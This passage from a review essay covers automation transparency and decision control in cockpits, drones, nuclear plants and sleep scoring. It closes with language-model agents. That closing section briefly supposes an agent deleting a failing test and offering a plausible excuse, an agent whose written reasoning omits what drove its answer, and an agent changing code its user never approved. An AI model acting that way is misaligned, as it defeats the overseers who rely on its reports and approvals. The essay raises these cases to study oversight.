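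Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a drone's journey, but the aid adds only 10. With the first display, the student has to work out the travel time herself and can't see the aid's estimate. The second shows the aid's total, which is four minutes lower than hers. With the third, she can compare the 10 above the bar with the 14 on the map and find the mistake.

The levels are less clearly separated than the table suggests. The symbols above the bars explain a calculation at least as much as they predict an outcome. Gegoff and colleagues added the list of counted hazards at the third level, while Tatasciore and colleagues described it as second-level information. Each level also includes everything below it, as van de Merwe and colleagues found in all 17 experiments. If people do better at the third level than at the first, the reason could be the kind of information or the amount.

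### Choosing plans and rerouting convoys

The first well-known test of the three levels gave encouraging results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded land, air and sea vehicles defending a base. An intelligent agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best plan. At the lowest level, they saw only the basic plan. The next level added the agent's reasons, and the highest added its projections and how uncertain they were.

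As transparency increased, participants accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones. They didn't take longer, and neither their own ratings nor their eye movements indicated a higher workload. The evidence that trust increased was weaker, since the increase appeared only in some blocks of the data. No measurements of situation awareness were reported, although the model predicts that transparency improves it.

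Wright and colleagues found that more information could also do harm. Their participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to accept an agent's suggested route changes. In the first experiment, participants had information about hazards on the current route but not on the alternative. Those who could see the agent's reasoning accepted fewer bad suggestions. When the display also included further, ambiguous information, participants became more complacent again and their trust became less accurate.

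In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference, probably because they could now judge its suggestions from the map. The ambiguous addition still seemed to encourage complacency, and people decided faster when they had it. An explanation that raises a question the operator can't answer may therefore be worse than a shorter one.

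### Three experiments in nuclear control rooms

Most of these experiments used students. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

In the first two of the three experiments, the researchers made the plant's local automation visible, including controllers, automatic programs and interlocks (which block unsafe combinations of settings). The more transparent designs displayed automatic activity next to the component concerned, gave details on separate screens and announced some events aloud. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the crews responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant, completed more of their goals and found the work less demanding. In the second experiment, operators rated their situation awareness higher when the announcements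 explained why equipment had failed, but not when they reported only what had failed.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures to start the plant from cold, while the crew watched and intervened when it was interrupted. In the less transparent version, operators had to infer the automation's progress from the plant's readings. The more transparent version had extra screens that showed the current step, any alerts, and lists of past and current actions. The extra screens made no difference to workload, situation awareness or the goals that crews achieved, but crews that had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less often.

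Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to automation that acts like an agent. But the third experiment differed from the others in at least two ways. The automation had taken over more of the work, and much of the new information was on separate screens, so operators had to look away from the plant to check on the agent. Displaying the agent's actions beside the pumps and valves they affected might have helped, but the experiment didn't test such a display.

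Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argued in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a later report for the US Department of Energy, that some automation should stay out of sight. Electronic stability control silently corrects a car that is losing its grip, and they saw little technical reason to show drivers how it works. MCAS also acted silently, and Boeing had once considered a light to warn pilots of an MCAS failure. But drivers hardly ever have to take over from stability control, whereas the 737 MAX crews had to recognise what MCAS was doing and stop it. How useful a display is depends partly on what its user may have to do.

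### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped their 17 experiments by what the person had to do.

| The person's job | Experiments | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the machine's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions about which proposals to accept, with no change in workload and mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the machine and intervene | 5 | Moderate gains in awareness and performance, often with less workload, but not in the third nuclear experiment |
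| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern, and little data on performance |

They concluded that transparency was promising for the first two jobs. It may be less useful to people who only monitor, since they can't act on what they learn. The experiments can't confirm this, because monitoring alone gives researchers little performance to measure. The evidence was also thin, as 12 of the 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

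A 2023 statistical meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens was more favourable. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), it found that transparency made people faster and more accurate, improved their situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation. The size of the accuracy gain is less clear, because Pharmer and colleagues call it large in one place and small to medium in another.

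In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, but one that varies too much for ten studies to estimate its average precisely.

Suppose ten experiments, each with two groups of 40 people, find an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations. If the true gain is the same in every experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.16 to 0.44, which is good evidence of a benefit. If the true gains vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval widens to between about −0.04 and 0.64, and the analyst can no longer rule out an average gain of zero.

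This much variation is unsurprising. The meta-analysis by Sargent and her co-authors covered displays of raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, which may affect people quite differently. Skraaning and colleagues found that even designers who used the SAT model placed the same kind of information at different levels, including within the laboratory that had created the model. Many of the experiments also lacked a control condition without transparency information.

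Results can also depend on how situation awareness is measured. In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved situation awareness when researchers stopped the simulation to ask participants questions, but not when the same participants rated their own awareness. Such ratings may mainly reflect how confident people are that they understand the situation.

The three reviews therefore contradict one another less than they seem to. Van de Merwe and colleagues counted results and looked for patterns by type of task, without measuring the average effect. Rajabiyazdi asked whether there was an average gain across all comparable studies, which is a harder test to pass. The reviews don't explain why a particular display helps, which may be because it lets people check the machine better or simply because it persuades them to agree with it.

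### Better checking or more agreement

These two effects are easy to confuse, because an aid in an experiment is usually right. If it is right three times out of four, people who agree with it more often will usually score better, even if they have stopped checking it. To tell the effects apart, researchers have to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

Tatasciore and colleagues compared a lower-transparency display with a higher-transparency one in a 2024 experiment with 131 students. Each student completed 100 missions with each display, and the Recommender was right in 75% of them. Students who saw no confidence ratings accepted 91% of the correct recommendations with the higher-transparency display and 85% with the lower one. They rejected wrong recommendations at nearly the same rate with both, 73% and 72%. With the higher-transparency display, they also made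 correct decisions about a second faster and found the work slightly easier.

Overall, the share of missions in which these students chose the right vehicle rose from about 82% to just under 87%. They had chosen correctly in 84% of practice missions without the aid. With the less transparent display, the aid saved them about two seconds per mission but doesn't seem to have made them more accurate. The comparison with practice is imperfect because the students had less experience at that point.

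Signal detection theory, which Woods applied to expert systems, can separate this result into two changes. Sensitivity, or how well students told good advice from bad, rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and their criterion moved further towards agreement, from −0.23 to −0.40. The table shows what each change would have done by itself, calculated with the standard form of the model. The percentages in the first and last rows differ slightly from the observed ones because they are calculated from group averages.

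| Change | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None: the less transparent display | 87% | 75% |
| Better checking only | 91% | 81% |
| More agreement only | 90% | 69% |
| Both: the more transparent display | 93% | 75% |

On this reading, the students checked the advice better but also became more willing to agree with it, which cancelled the benefit when the advice was wrong. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a clear improvement, even though the students handled the aid's mistakes no better.

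The calculation assumes that good and bad advice were equally easy to judge from the display, which may not be true. When the Recommender overlooked a hazard, the main sign was a missing symbol above a bar, the kind of cue that some pilots in Sarter and Woods's cockpit experiment were slow to notice. The fuller display may have made correct calculations easy to confirm but left omissions hard to spot. The students also couldn't reject advice whenever they found an error, because in some missions the Recommender's mistake was too small to change the right choice.

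Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency helps people adjust to how reliable an aid is. Their 193 participants used an aid that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time, and judged both whether its information was accurate and whether to follow it. People who used the less reliable aid tended to reject correct advice, and the more transparent display removed this tendency. It didn't stop users of the more reliable aid from accepting its occasional bad advice, probably because they had learned that checking was seldom worth the effort and so didn't study the display.

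In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots working as ground operators checked a flight planner's recommended diversions less when the planner was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the explanation has already answered the pilots' questions, but is dangerous if the explanation only sounds convincing. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

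Almost all of these displays gave people a recommendation, which may itself cause some of the bias. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) therefore tested extra information with and without a recommendation.

### Letting people choose how much to see

People might study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The task was again to choose a vehicle, with an aid that was right 80% of the time. In some missions the experimenters fixed the display at low or high transparency, and in others the students chose the level themselves.

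Students chose the fuller display in 41% of missions on average, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. Their choices varied widely. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never chose the fuller display and 12 chose it every time. In the first, students chose it mostly for missions they had rated as harder. Telling them that a mistake would cost them more money made no reliable difference.

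Students were no better at distinguishing good advice from bad when they could choose the display than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, having the choice also increased their workload. Students may have misjudged when they needed more information, but the experiments can't show whether they did. Students asked for the fuller display on harder missions, so comparing their results with and without it would mix the effect of the display with the effect of mission difficulty.

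Surprisingly, fixed displays with high transparency did not reliably improve sensitivity in either experiment. The first experiment mixed low and high transparency from mission to mission, which may have made it harder for students to develop a routine. In the second, each display had its own block of 50 missions. Students who used the fuller display in the first block did no better than those with the simpler one, but by the third block they were more accurate and faster. This suggests that people need practice to benefit from a detailed display, so an experiment lasting an hour or two may underestimate how much it would help someone who uses it every day.

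Tatasciore and colleagues combined these two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. Across all six, higher transparency improved sensitivity, shortened decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. People accepted more of the correct advice and were more inclined to agree, but they didn't reject more of the wrong advice. The 2024 pattern therefore extends beyond a single experiment, though all six come from one research group and use one kind of task.

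### Explanations in advance and confidence ratings

A designer can also explain a machine before anyone uses it. Pharmer and colleagues tested this with a ship-steering game in which an aid called Caskade advised students how to avoid another vessel. The rules of the road generally favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, students had often rejected Caskade's advice to turn left, even when turning left was safer.

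For the new experiment, the researchers changed the aid so that it took the rules into account, and told the 72 students that it did. The students followed 61% of the correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues treat this as a substantial rise from the earlier study and attribute it to the explanation. Students also followed 68% of the aid's bad advice, down from 85%, which suggests that they weren't just agreeing with the aid more often.

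This evidence is weaker than it looks because Pharmer and colleagues compared their results with those of a previous study instead of a control group, and the aid had changed along with the instructions. They also give two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often students in the earlier study had followed advice to turn left. If 63% is the right one to compare, there was no rise. They report an improvement in safety in one part of the paper and none in another. To test the explanation properly, they would have to give the new aid to two groups and explain it to only one.

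Their second experiment did have a control group. Half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, shown as a percentage beside it. The percentages made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid.

Caskade's confidence ratings fell as the problems got harder, but by much less than its accuracy did. On the easiest problems, it was never wrong and reported a confidence of 75% to 80%. On the hardest, it was wrong 41% of the time and still reported 65% to 69%. Students received feedback after every problem, so they could learn that the hard ones were risky. They followed the advice less on those problems, whether or not they saw the ratings.

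Tatasciore and colleagues used more accurate confidence ratings in their 2024 experiment. About half of the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these ratings meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often it was right. These students rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident, but they also rejected more of the correct advice at the lower rating. The gains and losses roughly balanced, and students with ratings did no better overall than those without them. The ratings also did not make the more transparent display any more useful, although the researchers had hoped that a low rating would prompt students to look at the explanation.

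McGuirl and Sarter had obtained better results in 2006 with pilots who used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow its bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low, so a pilot could do well by doing the opposite of what the aid recommended when its confidence was low. But advice that is right 60% of the time is still better to follow than to reject, unless the person has other evidence. A low confidence rating on such advice is useful only if it leads the person to check, which requires both time and information.

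### The cost of reading

A more detailed display also takes time and attention. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only two experiments in which transparency increased a measure of workload. In one, people monitoring a robot that accompanied soldiers took longer glances at its display when it contained more symbols. The extra looking may have been useful, since their situation awareness also improved.

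In the other study, people supervised a robot that sent messages about its movements. The shorter messages said that the robot had seen an obstacle and was turning, and the longer ones added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Participants who received the longer messages reported a higher workload but showed no gain in awareness or performance. They had more to read, and they could easily have guessed the reason for the turn.

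In the vehicle task, by contrast, the fuller display usually made people faster. It gave them more to read but did part of the calculation for them. The number of items on a screen is therefore a poor measure of how much work the user has to do.

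## Experiments that vary decision control and transparency together

The experiments on transparency varied what people saw but not how much authority they had. Olson and Sarter also varied the display, but all their pilots worked under management by consent. To find out whether a display helps people more when they can act on it, researchers have to vary both the display and people's authority, and test every combination.

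### Adding up or interacting

The effects of decision control and transparency might add up, or they might interact, so that the benefit of one depends on the other. For example, an experimenter could give pilots some faulty descent plans and count how many they stop. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Faulty plans stopped | Effects add up: autopilot acts unless stopped | Effects add up: autopilot waits for approval | Effects interact: autopilot acts unless stopped | Effects interact: autopilot waits for approval |
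|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan hidden | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Plan displayed | 60% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Gain from the display | 20 points | 20 points | 10 points | 30 points |

If the effects are additive, the display improves the result by 20 points under either rule, and a designer can decide whether to include it without knowing who will have authority. If they interact as in the last two columns, the improvement is three times as large when the autopilot waits as when it doesn't, and waiting has no effect when the plan is hidden. A researcher who compared only the worst design with the best would find a rise from 40% to 70% in both cases and couldn't tell whether the effects were additive.

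The two factors can also interact by substituting for each other. Each alone might then raise the figure to 68%, and both together to only 70%.

An interaction is harder to detect than an average effect of the same size. In both halves of the table, the display's average gain across the two rules is 20 points. If each pilot meets one faulty plan under one design, an experiment needs about 185 pilots for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. The interaction, the difference between gains of 10 and 30, is also 20 points, but detecting it takes about 740 pilots because subtracting one gain from the other leaves twice as much random error as averaging them. A small experiment that finds no significant interaction is therefore poor evidence that the effects are simply additive.

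### Who switches the automation on

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) varied both decision control and transparency with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks. They kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, pressed buttons when lights came on, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks near a set level.

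A program estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the program picked the task whose automation would reduce the workload most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back to the pilot. With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest handing a task over or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the program made the change itself, and the pilot could not start or reverse a handoff.

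The transparent display had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the two limits. The opaque display lacked this panel but kept the automation switches. Pilots using the opaque display could therefore see the state of the automation but not the reasons for a handoff.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the opaque display with voluntary handoffs was the best combination, with lower workload, better situation awareness and more trust. They thought the panel gave pilots more to read when they were already busy, while making the handoff decision themselves let pilots prepare. They recommended this combination as the default for Army aircraft, with fuller explanations available on request or in training. The workload result was unexpected because they had predicted that transparency would reduce workload, and the reviews that Pharmer and colleagues cite had found transparency generally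 helpful.

The averages for each combination support only part of this conclusion. The researchers reversed the performance scores and viewing time for their analysis, but the table below shows them in their original direction.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
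| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Score for radio calls | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is fairly strong. Pilots who chose their own handoffs handled radio calls much better and showed a better understanding of the situation when researchers froze the simulation to question them. But one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which gave an obvious advantage to pilots who had pressed the switches themselves. The automation was also designed to be imperfect, scoring about 80% on most tasks, so pilots could improve their results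 by handing over tasks they were doing badly and keeping those they were doing well.

These results also bear on Rouse's argument that the person who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it. Forced handoffs spared pilots the decision, yet the researchers found no overall effect of the handoff method on workload. Voluntary handoffs may have worked well because the program prompted pilots with a red switch, so they had to respond but didn't have to notice that they were overloaded.

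The evidence on trust is weaker. Pilots' ratings of the automation barely differed between conditions. Of the separate trust measures, only viewing time on the automated fuel task differed significantly, and only between the two handoff methods. Vogl and colleagues interpreted less viewing as more trust, but a pilot who chooses when to hand over a task can pick a moment when it needs little watching. And when automation performs only slightly better than a novice, watching it less isn't necessarily good judgement.

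The case for the opaque display is much weaker, because several averages contradict it. Self-rated workload was nearly the same in all four conditions. The claim that transparency raised workload came from a combined test of ten measures. When the researchers tested the measures separately, the display affected only multitasking efficiency and responses to the lights, and both were better on average with the panel. Projection was also better with the panel, although the researchers report the opposite in their summary. The confusion may have arisen because they reversed the performance scores so that a higher number meant more workload, but later described pilots with high scores on these measures as the efficient ones.

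Comprehension was the main exception, since it was lower with the panel. The panel reduced it by 0.13 when the program forced the handoffs but by only 0.03 when pilots decided, a significant interaction. This fits the idea that people cope better with extra information when they have control. Projection also showed an interaction, but here the panel helped more when pilots had less control, raising projection by 0.51 under forced handoffs and by 0.18 under voluntary ones. Pilots who can't stop the next handoff may have more use for a display that helps them foresee it.

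The two factors weren't fully separate either. The panel gave pilots some influence over how the program made its decisions, so the transparent conditions gave them more control as well as more information. The panel's explanations were also of limited use, because knowing that the workload estimate has crossed a limit doesn't help anyone tune a radio or balance fuel. A display of an autopilot's descent plan, by contrast, helps a pilot judge the descent.

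Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation lacked the complexity, stress and motion of real flight, and that ten minutes is a short time to develop trust. The automation's reliability also never changed, so the experiment couldn't show which combination would best help pilots notice a decline.

### Whether the machine proposes an answer

Designers can also vary decision control by changing whether the machine recommends an option, while leaving the final decision to the person. Gegoff and colleagues did this with 142 students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles. In one block of 60 missions the aid recommended a vehicle, and in the other it didn't. One group saw only the map and the basic facts about each mission. A second also saw the aid's calculated scores for each vehicle, and a third saw the adjustments behind those scores. The calculations sometimes contained errors, and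 in 17.5% of missions these were large enough to make the aid recommend the wrong vehicle.

When the aid made recommendations, students with extra information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, about half a standard deviation better than those without it. When it made no recommendations, extra information produced no significant improvement and students found the work more demanding. However, the effect of extra information did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.28), so these results don't establish that it helps only alongside a recommendation.

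The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, thinking that students without a recommendation would study the information more closely and benefit more from it. These students did seem to study it more closely. After each choice, students with extra information judged whether it was accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than one mission in a block of 60. Over the same missions, recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%. On these figures, the benefit of recommendations far outweighed the small loss of scrutiny.

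As in the earlier vehicle experiments, participants were faster with the fuller display. Students who saw only the aid's scores took about 20 seconds to reach a correct decision, while those who also saw the adjustments took about 16 seconds and reported a lower workload.

In *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) also varied what the machine proposed, and found that seeing the reason for a proposal greatly affected whether people accepted it. They recruited 120 students each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The students identified targets while supervising five simulated drones, which they had to keep apart and out of hazard areas.

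One group of students had no help with this. A second had a display that highlighted predicted conflicts but left them to plot a new path. A third had a planner that offered a new path when it detected a conflict, without marking where the conflict was. The last group had both the highlighting and the planner. Students who used the planner had to click a button to accept its path, which they couldn't see beforehand. They could always ignore it or plot their own. The planner was completely reliable, but 10% of the alerts that triggered it were false.

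American and Turkish students accepted an average of about 5.5 paths when they had the planner alone and 13.2 when highlighting also showed them the conflict. Taiwanese students accepted 11.3 and 14.7, respectively. Accepting every path would have prevented all the damage from drones coming too close together and added only a few unnecessary detours, so accepting more paths was mostly an improvement in this task.

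Highlighting also weakened the link between trust and acceptance. With the planner alone, students who trusted the system more tended to accept more of its paths, with a correlation of 0.30. When highlighting showed them the conflict, the correlation fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant. Chien and colleagues argue that people rely on trust when they can't observe what they need to know. By that reasoning, students who could see two drones converging needed less trust in the planner to accept its new path for one of them.

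Drones came too close together least often with both aids and most often with neither, while either aid alone gave similar results. This is roughly the pattern that additive effects would produce, but it doesn't rule out an interaction. The four conditions form a complete two-by-two design, crossing highlighting with the planner. Chien and colleagues analysed them as four levels of a single factor, so they never tested whether highlighting helped more with the planner than without it.

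Highlighting also had a drawback, because drones did worst at avoiding hazard areas when students had highlighting alone and best when they had no aid. The researchers suspected that the highlighted conflicts between drones drew attention away from the hazards, which the aid marked only with small dots. A display that improves one decision can therefore harm another that competes for the same person's attention.

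The researchers attributed the differences between countries to culture. They had predicted, for example, that Taiwanese students would defer more to a machine they didn't understand. But the American students were studying information science while the others were studying business, and the groups may also have differed in their experience with computers. A safer conclusion is that some groups have a much greater need than others to see a reason before they accept a machine's proposal.

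### When the suggestion arrives

A proposal may influence people less if they have already reached their own judgement. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested this with eight professional sleep scorers, who marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. An AI system highlighted where an arousal had probably begun, and scorers could accept, adjust or ignore its suggestions, or add arousals themselves.

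In two conditions, the scorer saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other two, she first marked the recording alone and then revised her work with the AI's help. For each timing, one condition showed only the suggestions, and the other also showed the AI's confidence, the threshold it used, and the signals that contributed most to each suggestion.

During the later review, transparent help improved the marking of individual arousals by about 30% compared with opaque help. Bringing in the AI later also improved the total count, which matters most for diagnosis. Both transparency and later help took more time, and most scorers preferred suggestions from the start. Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

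Part of this pattern may come from differences between the recordings. All eight scorers worked on recordings from the same four patients, but each combination of timing and transparency used a different patient. If one patient's arousals were unusually easy to recognise, the combination used for that patient would look better than it was. The researchers chose recordings on which the AI had performed about equally well, and devised a measure that compares the scorers' results with the AI's on the same recording. These steps reduce the problem but may not remove it, because a recording that is easy for an AI may still be hard for a person.

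Another difficulty is that Kraft and colleagues compared the scorers mainly with the clinical labels they had used to train the AI. Experts disagree so much about arousals that agreement among the annotators was only slightly better than chance. A scorer who accepted more suggestions would tend to move closer to the AI's training labels, whether or not she checked the suggestions well. As in the vehicle experiments, an apparent improvement could therefore come from better checking or just from agreeing with the AI more often.

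Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. Kraft and colleagues analysed logarithms, which turn equal percentage gains into equal differences. Suppose transparency raises a score from 40 to 52 with early help and from 60 to 78 with late help. Both gains are 30%, so there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale. In points, the gains are 12 and 18, so the gain is 50% larger with late help. A clinic that wants to know how many more arousals its staff will find needs the comparison in points.

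### Which joint claim survives

The four experiments used "decision control" for different things.

| Experiment | What changed about decision control | What changed about transparency | Evidence on an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogl and colleagues | Whether the pilot or the program made each handoff | A panel with the workload estimate and its limits | Significant for comprehension and projection, in opposite directions |
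| Gegoff and colleagues | Whether the aid recommended a choice | The aid's scores and the adjustments behind them | Tested, not significant |
| Chien and colleagues | Whether the aid offered a new path | Highlighting of the predicted conflict | Not tested |
| Kraft and colleagues | Whether the scorer judged the recording before seeing the AI's suggestions | Confidence, threshold and influential signals | Hard to separate from differences between patients |

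Only the Army experiment took away a person's right to decide. In the other three, people always made the final choice, and the researchers varied whether or when a proposal appeared. These three experiments can show how information affects people's use of authority, but not how the value of that information changes when people have no authority.

Recommendations are also hard to separate from transparency. A recommendation reveals something about the machine's assessment, and a machine that makes no recommendation has none to explain. Gegoff and colleagues therefore called their displays "additional information" and reserved "transparency" for the conditions with recommendations.

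Explanations can change how much control people feel they have. *The Transparency Paradox* describes an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with recommendations from an AI. Students who received detailed explanations felt slightly less autonomy than those who received minimal ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Perhaps a thorough argument for one option makes people feel less free to choose another. The effect reversed among students who were especially open to new ideas.

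Decision control and transparency can each change how people work with a machine, and the effect of one sometimes depends on the other. The size and even the direction of that dependence vary with the task and with what researchers measure. Designers therefore have reason to test a display under the authority rule they intend to use, because results under another rule may not carry over.

The experiments haven't proven the stronger claim that transparency helps more when people have the authority to act on it. The Army pilots' comprehension scores give it some support, but their projection scores suggest the opposite. The experiments also don't establish that the effects of authority and transparency are additive, because the only clear test that found no interaction varied recommendations rather than authority.

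Comparing the four autopilots for the Midway descent, which differ only in whether they display the plan and whether they wait for approval, would be a more direct test. An experimenter could mix a few faulty plans with good ones and count how often pilots stopped each kind, so that pilots who stopped plans indiscriminately wouldn't appear to have good judgement. Each pilot could get only one faulty plan, because after finding one she would look harder for the next. Detecting an interaction as large as the one in the invented example would take about 740 pilots, roughly thirty times as many as the Army tested.

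## From automation to AI assistants and agents, 2020 to 2026

The autopilots, planners and recommenders in these experiments each did a job that a designer had defined in advance, whereas a language-model agent can take on a job first defined in the user's request. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of writing to produce text. An agent built on one can also use tools, such as a calendar or a programmer's command line, and work through many steps by itself.

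### What changes with a language-model agent

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant asked to organise a user's busy week. The user has stated some of her preferences, and the assistant has to infer the rest from her past behaviour. She may be happy for it to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. This difficulty doesn't arise with the VNAV function, because a clearance states the altitude and the designers have already decided which actions require the pilot to press a button.

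An agent also makes much of its plan while it works. After a user approves its plan to repair one program, the agent may discover that the fault lies in a different program and start changing that one instead, which the user hasn't approved.

Reasons were the hardest thing to get from an older cockpit display. An AI agent readily gives reasons in fluent prose, but they are hard to check. Mirsky and colleagues cite research in which a language model's written reasoning omitted factors that had influenced its answer. Suppose an agent deletes a software test that keeps failing and explains that the test was out of date. That may be true, or the agent may have deleted the test to make the failure disappear. The explanation would sound equally plausible either way. A log of the agent's commands would show that it deleted the test, but not why.

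The length and speed of the work have also changed. A pilot approves one descent, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps while its user is in a meeting.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) contrasts older automation, which follows fixed rules and waits for someone to activate it, with AI systems that learn, start actions themselves and produce uncertain results. This contrast is too sharp for aviation, where MCAS activated itself and the 737-300's fixed rules often surprised its pilots. Xu also expects AI to bring back familiar problems, including reduced situation awareness, lost manual skill and difficulty taking over.

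### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) blamed this assumption on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and on the car industry's six levels of self-driving. He proposed measuring automation and human control separately, so that a machine could rate high on both. One of his examples is a device that gives a patient pain medicine after surgery.

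| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and the machine chooses a safe dose from sensor readings and data about her illness |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses every dose from the time of day, her activity and her sensor readings |

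Shneiderman usually aims for the top right design, which combines high human control with high automation, particularly for complex, varied and poorly understood tasks. He makes exceptions for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act faster than a person can, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. He also warns against excessive automation, citing MCAS as an example, and against excessive human control, which he would limit with devices such as a lock that keeps a drunk driver from starting the car.

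His design principles would suit most of the machines in the cockpit studies. They include a continuous display of relevant objects and actions, feedback on each user action, and actions that users can take in small steps and reverse. But he rejects the idea of the machine as a team player, and names Johnson and colleagues' coactive design as an example of it. He sees computers as tools that people operate. Both sides want users to see what the machine is doing and be able to redirect it, so they disagree more about responsibility than about displays.

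The pain device combines high human control with high automation because the patient decides when to request a dose and the machine decides how much to give. If she wants more than the limit allows, the machine's limit prevails in this design. The trade-off therefore disappears for the job as a whole but returns for any single decision on which person and machine disagree. Sheridan and Verplank's scale was meant for single decisions, so the two schemes conflict less than Shneiderman suggests. He acknowledges that nobody has an objective way to measure levels of control, which makes it hard to tell when a design has achieved both high human control and high automation.

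### A coding agent that works for a day

Most of his successful examples are familiar devices that quickly show the user what she will get. A phone camera, for example, adjusts its own focus and exposure but displays the picture before she takes it. A harder case for the framework is a software developer who asks an agent to move her company's billing program to a new database, a job she expects to take all day.

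She could ask to approve every step. If the agent takes 600 steps and she spends 20 seconds on each, approval will take three hours and 20 minutes and interrupt her 600 times. If only three of the steps are harmful, she will probably have approved many harmless ones before she reaches the first. Management by consent had the same weakness in easier conditions. The pilots who missed conflicts in Olson and Sarter's experiment had only one plan to check at a time. Mirsky and colleagues also warn that repeated requests can burden users, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

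She could instead approve only the steps that are hard to undo. If there are twelve and she gives each five minutes, she spends an hour and has time to read what she is approving. Her control over the other steps then depends on what she can see and reverse.

| Part of decision control | Who has it | What limits the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and choose | The agent, for nearly every step | She may not know that there was a choice |
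| Approve | The developer, for the kinds of action she has listed | She has to foresee which actions will be risky |
| Veto | The developer, at any time | She has to be watching |
| Execute | The agent | She could do the work herself, but more slowly |
| Take back | The developer, for changes to the code | She has to notice the fault, and can't unsend an email to a customer |

A programmer can take back an agent's changes because programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their code. This looks like her strongest power, but it depends on how much she can review. If the agent changes 4,000 lines and she can carefully review 400 an hour, the review would take ten hours, longer than the agent's working day. She will probably rely on automatic tests and the agent's own summary, and neither fully replaces a review. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues,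 2026) cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. Newer agents may do better, but passing the tests still would not guarantee that a change is acceptable.

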